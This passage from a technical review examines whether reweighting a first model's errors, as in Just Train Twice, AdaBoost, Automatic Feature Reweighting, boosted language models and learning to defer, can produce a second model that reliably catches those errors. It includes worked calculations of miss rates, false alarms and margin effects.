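About half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because only 23% of the training data are waterbirds. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. When Liu and colleagues instead used the true group labels to give extra weight to every bird on the "wrong" background and to no others, worst-group accuracy was only 75.9%. The errors corrected for the shortage of waterbirds as well as the backgrounds, and a person who knew only about the backgrounds would have missed the shortage.

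The particular images hardly mattered: when Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The errors seem to help JTT by identifying which kinds of image need more weight. This is a limitation for a checker, because if f fails on a gull whose beak is hidden by a branch, nothing in this result suggests that c would do better on that gull.

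The weighting was much heavier than AdaBoost's. With an error set of 260 images out of 4,795, AdaBoost would set λ to about 17, giving the errors half the total weight. At λ = 100, they have 85% of the weight, and the effective sample size is about 360 images. That can be enough for a pretrained network on a task with two answers, but harder tasks may need more data.

Liu and colleagues also tried updating the error set with the final network's own latest errors as it trained. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs, slightly above the standard method's. It was 86.8% with updates every 30 epochs, 72.1% with updates every 20 and 77.1% with updates every 10. Frequent updates make JTT more like CVaR DRO, whose selection drifted in the same experiments and at some points included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues leave open why a fixed set works better.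 AdaBoost also recalculates its weights, but it keeps every earlier model in the final vote. Here, a single network has to adjust to each new set and can lose what it learned from the last one.

An error set can be useful even if it includes many images from outside the minority groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) selected Waterbirds images by a different signal, a trained network's sensitivity to altered inputs, and flagged about twice as many images as the minority groups contain. Retraining still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, and the majority groups lost only one or two points. This was one run on one data set, but the paper plausibly explains that extra weight on an image the network already gets right does little damage, while a missed minority image gets no help.

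Mislabeled examples are a more harmful addition to the error set. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) gives an example from a sentence-pair task. In one sentence, Larry Gentilello says that no promising treatments exist, and in the other he says that effective treatments do. The network correctly answered "contradiction", but the pair was labeled "entailment", so it went into the error set and JTT multiplied the weight of the wrong label. Removing outliers from the error set before the second stage improved either worst-group or overall accuracy on two data sets. Wrong labels are especially harmful when training a checker, because they train c to reject correct answers from f.

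### Tuning requires knowledge of the blind spot

JTT does not use group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues used them to choose its settings. They tried several values of T, λ and the usual training parameters, and kept the combination with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Ordinary training tuned for worst-group accuracy did better than that on both datasets. With the same change, LfF's worst-group accuracy fell further, to 44.1% on Waterbirds and 24.4% on CelebA.

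Labelling takes little work. On Waterbirds, a validation set of 119 images worked as well as the full set of 1,199, although halving the smaller set reduced worst-group accuracy to 76.0%. Deciding what to label is harder, because someone must first suspect the background. A developer with no idea where f fails would have no groups to label and would probably tune for average accuracy.

A checker's designer, who has access to f, might get around this by running f on the validation set, finding its errors, and choosing the settings that give the lowest miss rate for an acceptable number of false alarms. This needs correct answers but no group labels. Liu and colleagues did not try it, and there would be few errors to measure with. If the 1,199 validation images had the same mix of groups as the training data, f would get about 32 of them wrong, so a measured miss rate of 50% could easily be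 off by 10 points or more.

### The results as evidence about a checker

Liu and colleagues report each network's accuracy, but not how often both are wrong about the same image. Their figures do limit how often that can happen. Among images of waterbirds on land, the ordinary network is wrong on 27.4%. The JTT network is at least 86.7% accurate in every group, so both networks can be wrong on at most 13.3% of these images. The miss rate, which is the share of the ordinary network's errors on which the JTT network is also wrong, is therefore at most 49% in this group. If the JTT network had a 13.3% error rate and its errors were independent of the ordinary network's within the group, both would be wrong on 3.6% of the images, and the miss rate would be 13%.

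So c would catch at least half of f's errors on waterbirds on land. The published figures are not enough to tell whether the extra weight causes this, because they don't include the miss rate of a second ordinary network trained from a different random start.

The fall in average accuracy means that the checker c raises more false alarms than it catches errors by f. On 10,000 images with the same mix of groups as the training data, f gets 270 wrong and c gets 670 wrong. Let s be the number of errors they share, which could be anywhere between 0 and about 200 given the published accuracies. Then c catches 270 − s of f's errors and raises 670 − s false alarms, a difference of 400 whatever s is. A checker as accurate as f would have raised one false alarm for each error it caught.

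Many of the false alarms must be on easy images. Even if c were wrong on 13.3% of the images in each of the other three groups, its average accuracy of 93.3% would still imply an error rate above 4% on landbirds on land, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training. A reviewer who looked through the flagged images would find many landbirds in forests that f had identified correctly.

The identification model is also a different model from f. Liu and colleagues stopped it early and regularised it much more strongly than the ordinary network, and it got 87.5% of the training images of waterbirds on land wrong. The ordinary network fails on 27.4% of such images in the test set. f would therefore get most images of this kind right, so the error set shows a region where f is weak but not which images in it f gets wrong.

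### Where the new errors appear

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, reran JTT with three random seeds and reported the accuracy of every group, which allows tighter limits. For CelebA, the last two columns of the table are calculated from these accuracies, with the ordinary network as f and the JTT network as c. Both columns give percentages of each group's images.

| Group | Ordinary training | JTT | Shared failures | False alarms |
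|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 96.2% | 90.6% | 0–3.8% | at least 5.6% |
| Men, not blond | 99.4% | 96.7% | 0–0.6% | at least 2.7% |
| Blond women | 85.3% | 61.6% | 0–14.7% | at least 23.7% |
| Blond men | 44.8% | 49.8% | 5.4–50.2% | unknown |

JTT was 5 points more accurate than f on blond men and nearly 24 points less accurate on blond women. Used as the checker c, it would wrongly contradict f on at least about a quarter of blond women. On blond men, f is wrong 55.2% of the time, and c's miss rate, the share of those errors it repeats, could be anywhere from 10% to 91%. The 5-point gain is therefore almost no evidence of whether c fails on the same men as f.

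This is well below the 81.1% that Liu and colleagues reported, and tuning may explain much of the difference. Alavi did not search for good settings for any method, but did use group labels to choose the epoch at which to stop training the final network. On Waterbirds, the identification model trained for one epoch instead of 60, and JTT reached 80.6%, up from 74.1% for ordinary training. But a developer who doesn't know f's blind spot can't tune for it, so the untuned result may be closer to what a checker would achieve in practice.

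### Data with more than one shortcut

Real data often have several misleading features, while Waterbirds has only one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a data set called UrbanCars to study this. Each image shows a car on a city or country background with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training data, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time. The table shows how many points of accuracy each method loses when one or both of these clues are misleading.

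| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT, T = 1 epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, T = 2 epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| LfF | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |

One extra epoch in the first stage reversed the result. After one epoch, the ordinary network's answers agreed with the background 83% of the time and with the object 61% of the time, so its errors were mostly images with a misleading background. After two epochs, both figures were a little over 70%, and more of the errors came from misleading objects. The final network relied less on whichever shortcut had caused most of the first-stage errors, and more on the other.

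Alavi saw the same pattern on UrbanCars with a one-epoch identification model. The loss from a misleading background shrank from 8.3 points to 1.2, while the loss from a misleading object grew from 10.1 to 16.4. Alavi uses a simplified linear model to explain that shortcuts can compensate for one another. If a picture shows a sedan on a city street with a cow beside it, a network that uses the background can partly offset the misleading effect of the cow. A network that has learned to ignore the background no longer has that help.

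JTT was still much better than ordinary training on images where both clues were misleading, and in Alavi's test its worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 71.2%. As a checker, it would probably catch many of f's errors on those images, but it would be wrong more often than f on sedans beside cows. The choice of T determines which of f's weaknesses the checker covers, and a designer who knew of only one shortcut would have no reason to look for problems with the other.

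With more shortcuts, the error set can contain none of the worst cases. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial clues, each of which matched the animal 95% of the time. All four clues mislead in about one picture in 160,000, so the 8,000 training pictures probably included no such case. Worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with ordinary training and 0.2% with JTT.

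### When errors are everywhere

JTT does best when the errors are few and similar to one another. Based on the published rates, its error set was about 5% of the training data on Waterbirds, 9% on CelebA, and 30% on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, the worst group was only 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and JTT gained the least, at 4.7 points.

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested it on a task with far more possible answers. They cut objects out of photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and shrank them to three sizes. They then placed each object in the centre or a corner of either its original background or a random one. Four-fifths of the training images were easy, with larger objects on their original backgrounds. The hard test images had small objects on random backgrounds.

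| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.8% | 66.7% | 57.6% | 65.9% |
| JTT | 60.9% | 53.1% | 46.5% | 53.5% |

JTT lost 11 to 14 points at every level of difficulty, including on the hard images it should have helped with. Fatima and colleagues suggest that the extra copies made the data harder to learn. A network that is wrong on a third of its test images probably has a large and varied error set if training stops early, and giving that set extra weight does not target any one weakness. Used as a checker, this network would contradict f's correct answer on at least 12% of all images. It might still catch some of f's errors, as any different network might, but a second ordinary network would be the better starting point.

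## Can a network that fits all its training data be trained this way?

A large network can classify every training example correctly and still be wrong on 5% of new inputs. If f is such a network, it makes no errors on its training data, so there are none to give extra weight to. The checker c is usually a large network too, and if it also fits every example, it may give the same answers however the examples were weighted. Labelling mistakes are another problem, because when an accurate model disagrees with a label, the label is often wrong.

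### Where to find the errors

Just Train Twice (JTT) takes its errors from a copy that stops training early. A developer can instead hold back a fifth of the labelled data, train f on the rest, and collect f's errors on the part it hasn't seen. To get errors from the whole data set, the developer can divide it into five parts, or folds, train five copies of f, each on a different four folds, and collect each copy's errors on the fold it hasn't seen. But these errors come from the copies rather than from f itself, and copies can differ a lot. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to tell cats from dogs from nine random starts. The networks were 80–85% accurate, but on average only 78% of them agreed on the label of a test image.

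Fresh labelled data provide f's own errors without reducing the data available to train it, but they are the most expensive source because f gets most of the newly labelled examples right. Developers can also search for inputs that make f fail, though these failures may not resemble those in ordinary use. The table assumes 10,000 labelled examples and a 5% error rate for f on new inputs.

| Source | Whose errors | Number of errors | Main drawback |
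|---|---|---|---|
| f's training data | f's | 0 | Nothing to learn from |
| Early-stopped copy | A less trained model's | Depends on the stopping time | Needs tuning |
| One held-out fifth | f's | About 100 | f has only 8,000 training examples |
| Five folds | Five copies' | About 500 | Five extra training runs |
| 10,000 fresh examples | f's | About 500 | 10,000 new labels |

### Weights that fade

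Once the developer has an error set, they need to know whether giving it extra weight changes c. Byrd and Lipton tested weighting on their cat and dog images, though they weighted whole classes rather than errors. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of dogs to 256:1 in favour of cats, and recorded how many test images each network classified as dogs.

The weights had a large effect on this number early in training, but after 1,000 epochs it had no clear relation to them. The networks also agreed on individual images about as much as networks that differed only in their random start. If the effect of error weights fades in the same way, c ends up with the miss rate of an ordinary second network.

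The effect of the weights takes time to fade, however. Byrd and Lipton saw it fade in BERT, a language model that they trained to recognise paraphrases, but the networks with the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually train BERT on a new task for three or four epochs, so they may stop while the weights still matter.

### Why the boundary ends up in the same place

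The cause is the usual loss function, cross-entropy. Let z be a yes/no model's score in favour of the correct answer. When z is large, the loss on that example is about e^(−z), which shrinks as z grows but never reaches zero. A network that already gets every example right can therefore keep reducing its loss by making all its scores larger.

A weight w changes the loss to w × e^(−z), which equals e^(−(z − ln w)). A weight of 256 has the same effect as subtracting ln 256, or about 5.5, from the score z. This matters a lot when scores are around 2 but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds.

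For example, suppose a model reads one number x and answers "yes" above a threshold b. The highest "no" example is at 2 and the lowest "yes" example is at 6. The model's score for "yes" is s(x − b), where the steepness s grows during training. With weight w on the "yes" example, these two examples have a combined loss of about

e^(−s(b − 2)) + w × e^(−s(6 − b)),

which is smallest at b = 4 − ln w/(2s). With w = 256, the threshold is 2.61 when s = 2, 3.72 when s = 10, and 3.97 when s = 100. It approaches 4, where it would have been without any weights.

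This is the *maximum-margin solution*, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain why weights don't move it in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and the extra copies don't change which boundary is farthest from the nearest examples.

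*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that if some linear boundary separates the data, a linear model approaches the maximum-margin solution under any positive weights, and the weights affect only the speed. The paper's bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t training steps, so halving it can mean going from a thousand steps to a million. Extra weight on examples near the boundary speeds this up. Since these tend to be the hard examples, weighting f's errors could bring c to the same solution it would reach without the weighting, only sooner.

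Xu and colleagues proved a weaker result for neural networks. Under certain conditions, the margin approaches its maximum width however the training examples are weighted, but two networks with equally wide margins can still have different boundaries. When no boundary separates the data, as often happens with simple models, the weights do affect the final solution.

Adding new examples can move the boundary even when reweighting existing ones can't. In the example above, a "yes" example at 4 would move the threshold to 3, whatever its weight. This is a strong reason to take errors from held-out or fresh data and include those examples in c's training. Even if the effect of their extra weight fades, c has then learned from inputs that f got wrong and never trained on. With errors from an early-stopped copy, c trains on the same examples as f, just with different weights on them.

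### Making the weights count

Weighting examples still has an effect if something stops the scores from growing. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, partly restored the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit parameter size and did not help. In a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, some of the effect remained after 1,000 epochs. Without batch normalisation, the effect disappeared. Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why.

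These findings may explain why JTT worked. Its image classifiers were a type that normally includes batch normalisation, and Liu and colleagues tuned the training for worst-group accuracy.

With L2 regularisation, however, the effect of a weight depends on the strength of the penalty. A weight of 256 puts the threshold at 2.61 if the penalty holds s at 2, and at 3.72 if it holds s at 10. So a developer who sets λ, the extra weight on the error set, to the relative harm of an unflagged error would not get that trade-off.

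Leaving examples out had a lasting effect, unlike weighting them. A developer training a checker could keep all 500 errors and only 500 of the 9,500 examples that f got right. The errors would then make up half of the training data, but the developer would have thrown away 90% of the examples.

Wang and colleagues changed the loss function instead. They replaced the e^(−z) tail with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/z. In the one-number example, the loss becomes roughly

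1/(s(b − 2)) + w/(s(6 − b)).

Here s divides both terms, so it doesn't affect the best threshold. With w = 256, the threshold stays at 2.24 however large the scores become.

They tested this loss on images of cats and dogs in a 10:1 ratio and on a small sample of the CelebA photographs, using networks that fitted all their training data. It improved test accuracy by up to 9 percentage points over weighted cross-entropy. Early stopping helped with both losses and reduced the difference between them, which remained significant only on the cats and dogs. These results show that weights can affect a network that fits all its training data. However, the weights came from known class or group sizes, so the tests do not show whether weighting errors produces a better checker.

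### Retraining only the last layer

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, introduced a method that addresses both the missing errors and the fading weights. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) trains a network on 80% of the data until it fits them, with no early stopping. It then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on the other 20%. Each of these held-out examples has a weight proportional to

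e^(−γp),

where p is the probability that the first network gave to the correct answer and γ sets the strength. With γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.01 has about 75 times the weight of one with p = 0.99. A further factor balances the classes. On Waterbirds, where the four groups make up between 1.2% and 73% of the training data, these settings gave each group between 15% and 31% of the weight.

A last layer can overfit too. The usual network for Waterbirds passes 2,048 features to its last layer, and the held-out fifth has only about 960 images, so some choice of weights for that layer probably fits them all. AFR limits this with early stopping in the second stage and a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values.

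The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The chest X-ray task is to detect pneumonia, and the misleading clue is which of two collections an image came from.

| Data set | JTT | AFR |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% (93.3%) | 90.4% (94.2%) |
| CelebA | 81.1% (88.0%) | 82.0% (91.3%) |
| MultiNLI | 72.6% (78.6%) | 73.4% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 69.3% (91.1%) | 68.7% (89.8%) |
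| Chest X-rays | 52.3% (64.2%) | 56.0% (70.1%) |

AFR did better than JTT on four of the five data sets. It added an average of 6% to the time of ordinary training, while JTT added 205%. AFR still needs examples with group labels for tuning, but on Waterbirds about five were enough for nearly the full gain.

AFR also shows that f's errors may reveal little about its blind spot. On CelebA, the worst group is blond men, and the second-worst group is 14 times as large, so it receives much more of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a network to find the weights that would best balance the groups, using only f's predictions and the correct answers, but it could not balance them. With true group labels, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to 86%. Any method that relies only on f's predictions, including JTT, has the same limit.

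Although AFR is meant to replace the original last layer, a developer could keep both and use the old one as f and the new one as c. Running the checker would then take almost no extra compute. But if the shared layers represent a gull and a crow in the same way, no last layer can tell them apart, and f and c will fail on the same inputs.

c could also raise many false alarms. On the chest X-rays, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 95.3% but only 4.4% on the worst group. In 10,000 images with the same mix of groups as the training data, f would make 470 errors and c about 2,990, so c's false alarms would outnumber the errors it caught by about 2,500.

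### Wrong labels in the error set

As f gets more accurate, labelling mistakes make up a larger share of its apparent errors. Suppose a random 1% of the labels in a yes/no task are wrong, and the developer compares f's answers with the labels on 10,000 held-out examples.

| True error rate of f | Real errors in the set | Wrong labels in the set | Share with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 95 | 16% |
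| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 91% |

AdaBoost's update gives half of the total weight to the error set. With a true error rate of 1%, a quarter of the weight would therefore train c to reject correct answers from f.

Repeated reweighting can do much worse when some labels are wrong. In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (2008), Long and Servedio constructed, for any rate of random labelling mistakes above zero, a simple data set that AdaBoost learns perfectly from correct labels. When labels are randomly wrong at that rate, AdaBoost does no better on it than a coin toss. The proof covers every boosting method that minimises a convex loss of the same general type, even with early stopping.

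The following numbers come from their construction with 10% of the labels wrong. The correct answer is always "yes", and AdaBoost combines two models that give positive scores for "yes" and negative scores for "no".

| Type of input | Share of inputs | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 25% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| C | 50% | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Model 1 is right about everything. If the labels are correct, AdaBoost can keep increasing model 1's vote until the combined answer is right everywhere. But if a tenth of the type A examples are mislabeled "no", the loss on those examples grows exponentially with the vote, and the total loss is lowest when the vote is about 1.3. Model 1 then adds only 0.065 to the scores of B and C.

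Model 2 can now reduce the loss, because it helps each B five times as much as it hurts each C. When the loss is at its minimum, Model 2's vote is about 2.0, and the combined score on C is 0.05 × 1.3 − 0.05 × 2.0 = −0.035. The system is wrong on half of all inputs, even though one of its two models is right on every input.

This proof is about a vote of many models and doesn't carry over directly to a single network trained once on new weights. There is less evidence on two-stage training. Removing outliers from JTT's error set improved its results on two data sets, which suggests that wrong labels do some harm there. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in one experiment, and class weights still had little effect on networks that fitted all the data. Such a network learns the wrong labels with or without extra weight. A loss function that makes the weights affect the result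 would probably also make the network more confident in the wrong labels.

People can recheck the error set before c trains on it, which is much less work than rechecking all the data. In the first row of the table, they would look at 590 examples instead of 10,000 and find 95 of the 100 wrong labels. In the other five cases, f's answer matches the wrong label, so the example never enters the error set.

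### Does it pay to push large networks apart?

If weights don't make c different from f, a developer could reward the difference directly. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* by adding a loss term that rewarded the members of an ensemble for making different predictions. Each ensemble had three or four networks and gave an answer by averaging their probabilities.

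The reward improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it worsened 61% and did not significantly change 29%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 71.1% with a moderate reward and to 70.2% with a strong one.

To find out why, Abe and colleagues looked at the test images on which the reward had produced the most disagreement, and found that an ordinary ensemble had classified most of them correctly. A reward that created disagreement only on errors would already be an error detector. Large networks are right and confident about most inputs, so most changes to their predictions can only do harm. Small networks are uncertain or wrong more often, which leaves more room for improvement.

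An ensemble averages the two networks' probabilities, while a checker flags an answer when they disagree. Suppose f gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9, and c gives it 0.4. The average is 0.65, so the ensemble still answers wrongly, but the checker flags it. If f's answer is right and the probabilities are the same, the ensemble answers correctly and the checker raises a false alarm. Lower ensemble accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the networks would be poor checkers for one another.

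But where a checker disagrees with f matters just as much. If f is right on 95% of inputs, then for every input where disagreeing could catch an error, there are 19 where it would be a false alarm. A general reward for disagreement treats all these inputs alike, while error weights at least emphasise the ones f got wrong.

Abe and colleagues also built more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. The best ensembles combined the most accurate networks, even though these made very similar predictions. This is not a good way to choose a checker, because two very accurate networks that make identical mistakes can form a good ensemble but catch none of each other's errors.

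### Boosted neural networks

Researchers began boosting neural networks in the 1990s, when networks were much smaller. *Boosting and Other Ensemble Methods* (Drucker, Cortes and colleagues, 1994) compared single networks, committees of independently trained networks and two versions of boosting on an optical character recognition task. A single network did best with little training data, and boosting did best with a lot.

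Schwenk and Bengio applied AdaBoost to neural networks in *Training Methods for Adaptive Boosting of Neural Networks* (1997). One of their data sets recorded the pen strokes of digits from 203 writers. The training data had 100 zeros drawn counterclockwise and only three drawn clockwise, so a model could get the clockwise zeros wrong and lose very little accuracy. In earlier work, they had sorted the digits into styles by hand. AdaBoost does not need this sorting because it raises the weight of the examples that earlier networks get wrong. The boosted system had an error rate of about 1.4%.

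Schwenk and Bengio (2000), in *Boosting Neural Networks*, also asked whether AdaBoost's weights on the training examples were responsible for the improvement. AdaBoost can either weight the loss directly or draw a random training set in which examples with larger weights appear more often. If boosting helped mainly by averaging varied networks, the random draws should have worked better. Schwenk and Bengio concluded that this randomness was not the main explanation.

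### Boosted language models

A language model chooses each token, or piece of text, from a vocabulary of many thousands, so AdaBoost needs some changes. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave every token in the training answers its own weight and raised the weights of the tokens that the latest model got wrong. AdaBoost usually requires an error rate below 50%, which doesn't suit such a large vocabulary, so the researchers instead required each new model to have a lower weighted error rate than the original pretrained model. Up to five models then voted on each token.

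With a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 54.0% to 57.0% on science questions and from 61.7% to 64.0% on mathematics. When the training questions were easy and the test questions hard, accuracy on mathematics rose from 33% to 37%. The baseline in these comparisons is a single model, so some of the improvement may come from using several models rather than from the weights.

*LLMBOOST* (Chen, Ai and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison because it also tests ordinary voting with the same number of models. Its second model learns to prefer the correct token to the wrong one the first model chose. The second model also receives the first model's hidden states, the internal signals from which the first model computes its answer. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of arithmetic problems.

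| Base model | One model | Two models, voting | Two models, LLMBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 58.1% | 59.8% | 61.2% |
| Llama 8B | 68.2% | 69.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 3B | 74.2% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 77.5% | 78.0% | 80.2% |

LLMBoost scored 1.4 to 3.6 points higher than voting, so having a second model doesn't explain all of its benefit. The extra gain may come from training on errors, using hidden states, or both. Two Qwen 3B models also scored 78.0%, slightly above the 77.5% of one Qwen 7B model.

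Access to hidden states could help a checker, since they may show where f was uncertain. But it could also lead c to repeat f's misreading of a question. We can't tell from the combined system's accuracy how often the second model would fail on the first one's errors as a separate checker. With Llama 8B, the boosted pair still made about 90% as many errors as the single model.

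## What if the second model only has to be right where the first is wrong?

The checkers described so far answer every question that f answers, and much of their training goes into questions that f already gets right. A checker with limited capacity might do better to neglect those and specialise in the rest. *Learning to defer* trains a model this way, although its original purpose was to let software share work with a human expert.

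### The expert, the predictor and the rule

A learning-to-defer system has three parts. The *expert* stays fixed during training. The *predictor* is a new model for the same task. The *rule* chooses which of the two answers each input, and that answer is final. In a hospital, the predictor could report on the X-rays it handles well, and the rule could send the others to a radiologist. The expert can also be a model. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, give the example of a language model that passes uncertain questions to a more advanced or specialised one.

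To use this for checking, a developer treats f as the expert and trains c as the predictor. The rule sends c the inputs on which f is likely to fail and keeps f's answer on the rest.

The main difference from a second solver is that the system uses only one answer per input, so it has nothing to compare that answer with, and a wrong routing decision goes unnoticed. In the worked case from the discussion of boosting, f gets 500 of 10,000 questions wrong, and c gets 10% of those and 30% of the others wrong. The table shows what happens in that case if a rule chooses between the two models instead of comparing their answers, assuming c's two error rates stay the same on the questions it receives.

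| Share of f's errors sent to c | Share of f's correct answers sent to c | Errors by f that stand | Errors by c | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 6% | 100 | 211 | 311 |
| 50% | 10% | 250 | 310 | 560 |

With a perfect rule, c's poor accuracy on the questions f gets right adds no errors, but with the worst of the three rules, the system makes more errors than f does alone. In the middle row, 100 of f's errors go uncorrected. c gives the right answer to 90 of those questions, so comparing the two models' answers would have flagged them.

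*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best possible rule for deferring to an expert. The rule sends an input to the expert if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the most likely answer. If the most likely answer has a probability of 70%, the input should go to a radiologist who is right in 80% of such cases, but not to one who is right in 60%.

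If the predictor could be any function, the best one would give the most likely answer to every input, which is also the aim of ordinary training. Specialising therefore helps only when limited capacity or data forces the predictor to be wrong on some inputs.

### A loss with one extra output

Mozannar and Sontag trained the predictor and the rule as a single network. For a task with K possible answers, the network has K + 1 outputs, and the extra one means "defer". The outputs are probabilities that sum to 1. Let p_y be the probability of the correct answer and p_D the probability of deferring, and let e be 1 if the expert gets the example right and 0 otherwise. The loss is

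−ln p_y − e ln p_D.

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which rewards the network for the correct answer on every example. The second term rewards it for deferring only on examples the expert gets right. On those examples the two terms conflict, because raising the probability of the correct answer lowers the probability of deferring, and vice versa.

A second version adds a parameter α:

−(αe + 1 − e) ln p_y − e ln p_D.

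The first term now has a weight of 1 on examples the expert gets wrong and α on those it gets right. If α is below 1, this upweights the expert's errors. With α = 1/19, each error counts 19 times as much in the first term as an example the expert gets right, which is the ratio AdaBoost would use for an expert with a 5% error rate. The second term trains the rule and has no counterpart in boosting.

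Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia, and the network gives 0.5 to "pneumonia", 0.2 to "healthy" and 0.3 to "defer". The table shows the loss and the outputs that would minimise it.

| | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 1.90 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Best outputs | p_y = 1/2, p_D = 1/2 | p_y = 1/3, p_D = 2/3 | p_y = 0, p_D = 1 |
| Expert wrong | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Best outputs | p_y = 1, p_D = 0 | p_y = 1, p_D = 0 | p_y = 1, p_D = 0 |

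If the radiologist missed the pneumonia, the network can reduce its loss only by raising p_y, whatever the value of α. If the radiologist found it, a network with α = 1 minimizes its loss by splitting its probability evenly between the right answer and deferring. With α = 0, raising p_y does not reduce the loss in these cases, so the network learns only to defer.

It therefore takes many similar examples to settle where an input should go. Let A be the expert's chance of being right on inputs of a given kind. Mozannar and Sontag proved that with α = 1 the loss is lowest when the output for each answer is that answer's true probability divided by 1 + A, and the output for deferring is A/(1 + A). Since the denominators are the same, "defer" has the largest output exactly when A is at least the probability of the most likely answer, which is when the best rule defers.

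This guarantee doesn't hold for lower values of α. If the expert's chance of being right doesn't depend on which answer is correct, a network with α = 0 will defer unless the expert is wrong more than half the time, even on inputs where the predictor could be certain. A checked model with 95% accuracy may be wrong that often on only a few inputs, so c would hardly ever answer.

The guarantee for α = 1 assumes that the network can represent any function. Mozannar and Sontag tested a case where it can't. Their data had two groups, and the expert was as accurate as possible on one of them. The predictor could only draw a straight boundary, so it couldn't fit both groups well. They compared the joint method with a staged one, which trains the predictor for average accuracy, trains a separate model to estimate whether the expert is right, and uses the one with higher confidence. In 200 trials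 with random data, the joint method with α = 0 beat the staged method by an average of 6.4 percentage points. With α = 1 it did no better than the staged method, because the predictor was still being trained to fit both groups.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) addresses this gap with losses designed for limited classes of models. These losses beat earlier ones in tests where some pair of predictor and rule in the class made no errors, but only matched the best earlier results in synthetic tests where every such pair made some errors.

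A shortage of data had a similar effect to a shortage of capacity. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert that recognised some of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and guessed on the rest. With the full training data, the joint method was on average about one percentage point more accurate than the staged one. With 2,000 training images and an expert that recognised five categories, the joint method reached 70.1% accuracy and the staged one 62.3%. Part of this advantage comes from training one network instead of two.

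In another test, the expert was a simulated human annotator with 95.2% accuracy. The joint system was right on 96.3% of images and the staged one on 95.1%. The joint predictor labeled only 52% of the images itself, but got 99.2% of those right. The staged predictor labeled 79% itself and got 96.1% of those right.

### How much can a specialist gain?

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on the difference between joint and staged training. It measures the complexity of a class of models by its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label yes or no in every possible combination. For predictors that draw a straight boundary using ten features, the VC dimension is 11.

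Let d_H be the VC dimension of the predictors and d_R that of the rules. Δ is the amount by which the staged system's error rate exceeds the joint system's, for the least favourable data and expert and the most favourable pair of classes with those dimensions. Then

1/(d_H + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ d_R/d_H.

A small example makes the lower bound plausible. Suppose there are 12 equally common inputs, and every predictor in the class gets at least one of them wrong, though training can determine which. The expert also gets one wrong. Average accuracy is the same wherever the predictor's mistake falls, so staged training may put it on the input that the expert gets wrong. No rule can then prevent the error, so the system is wrong 1/12 of the time. Joint training puts the predictor's mistake on a different input. The rule can leave that input to the expert, so the system makes no errors.

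For the ten-feature predictors, the theorem therefore guarantees that joint training gains at least 8.3 percentage points for some combination of data set and expert. With a VC dimension of a million, the guaranteed gain is about one fewer error per million predictions. The upper bound also shrinks if the rule is much simpler than the predictor. If the rule is as complex as the predictor, the upper bound is 100%, so it doesn't limit the gain. The two may well be equally complex in Mozannar and Sontag's network, where they share almost all of their layers.

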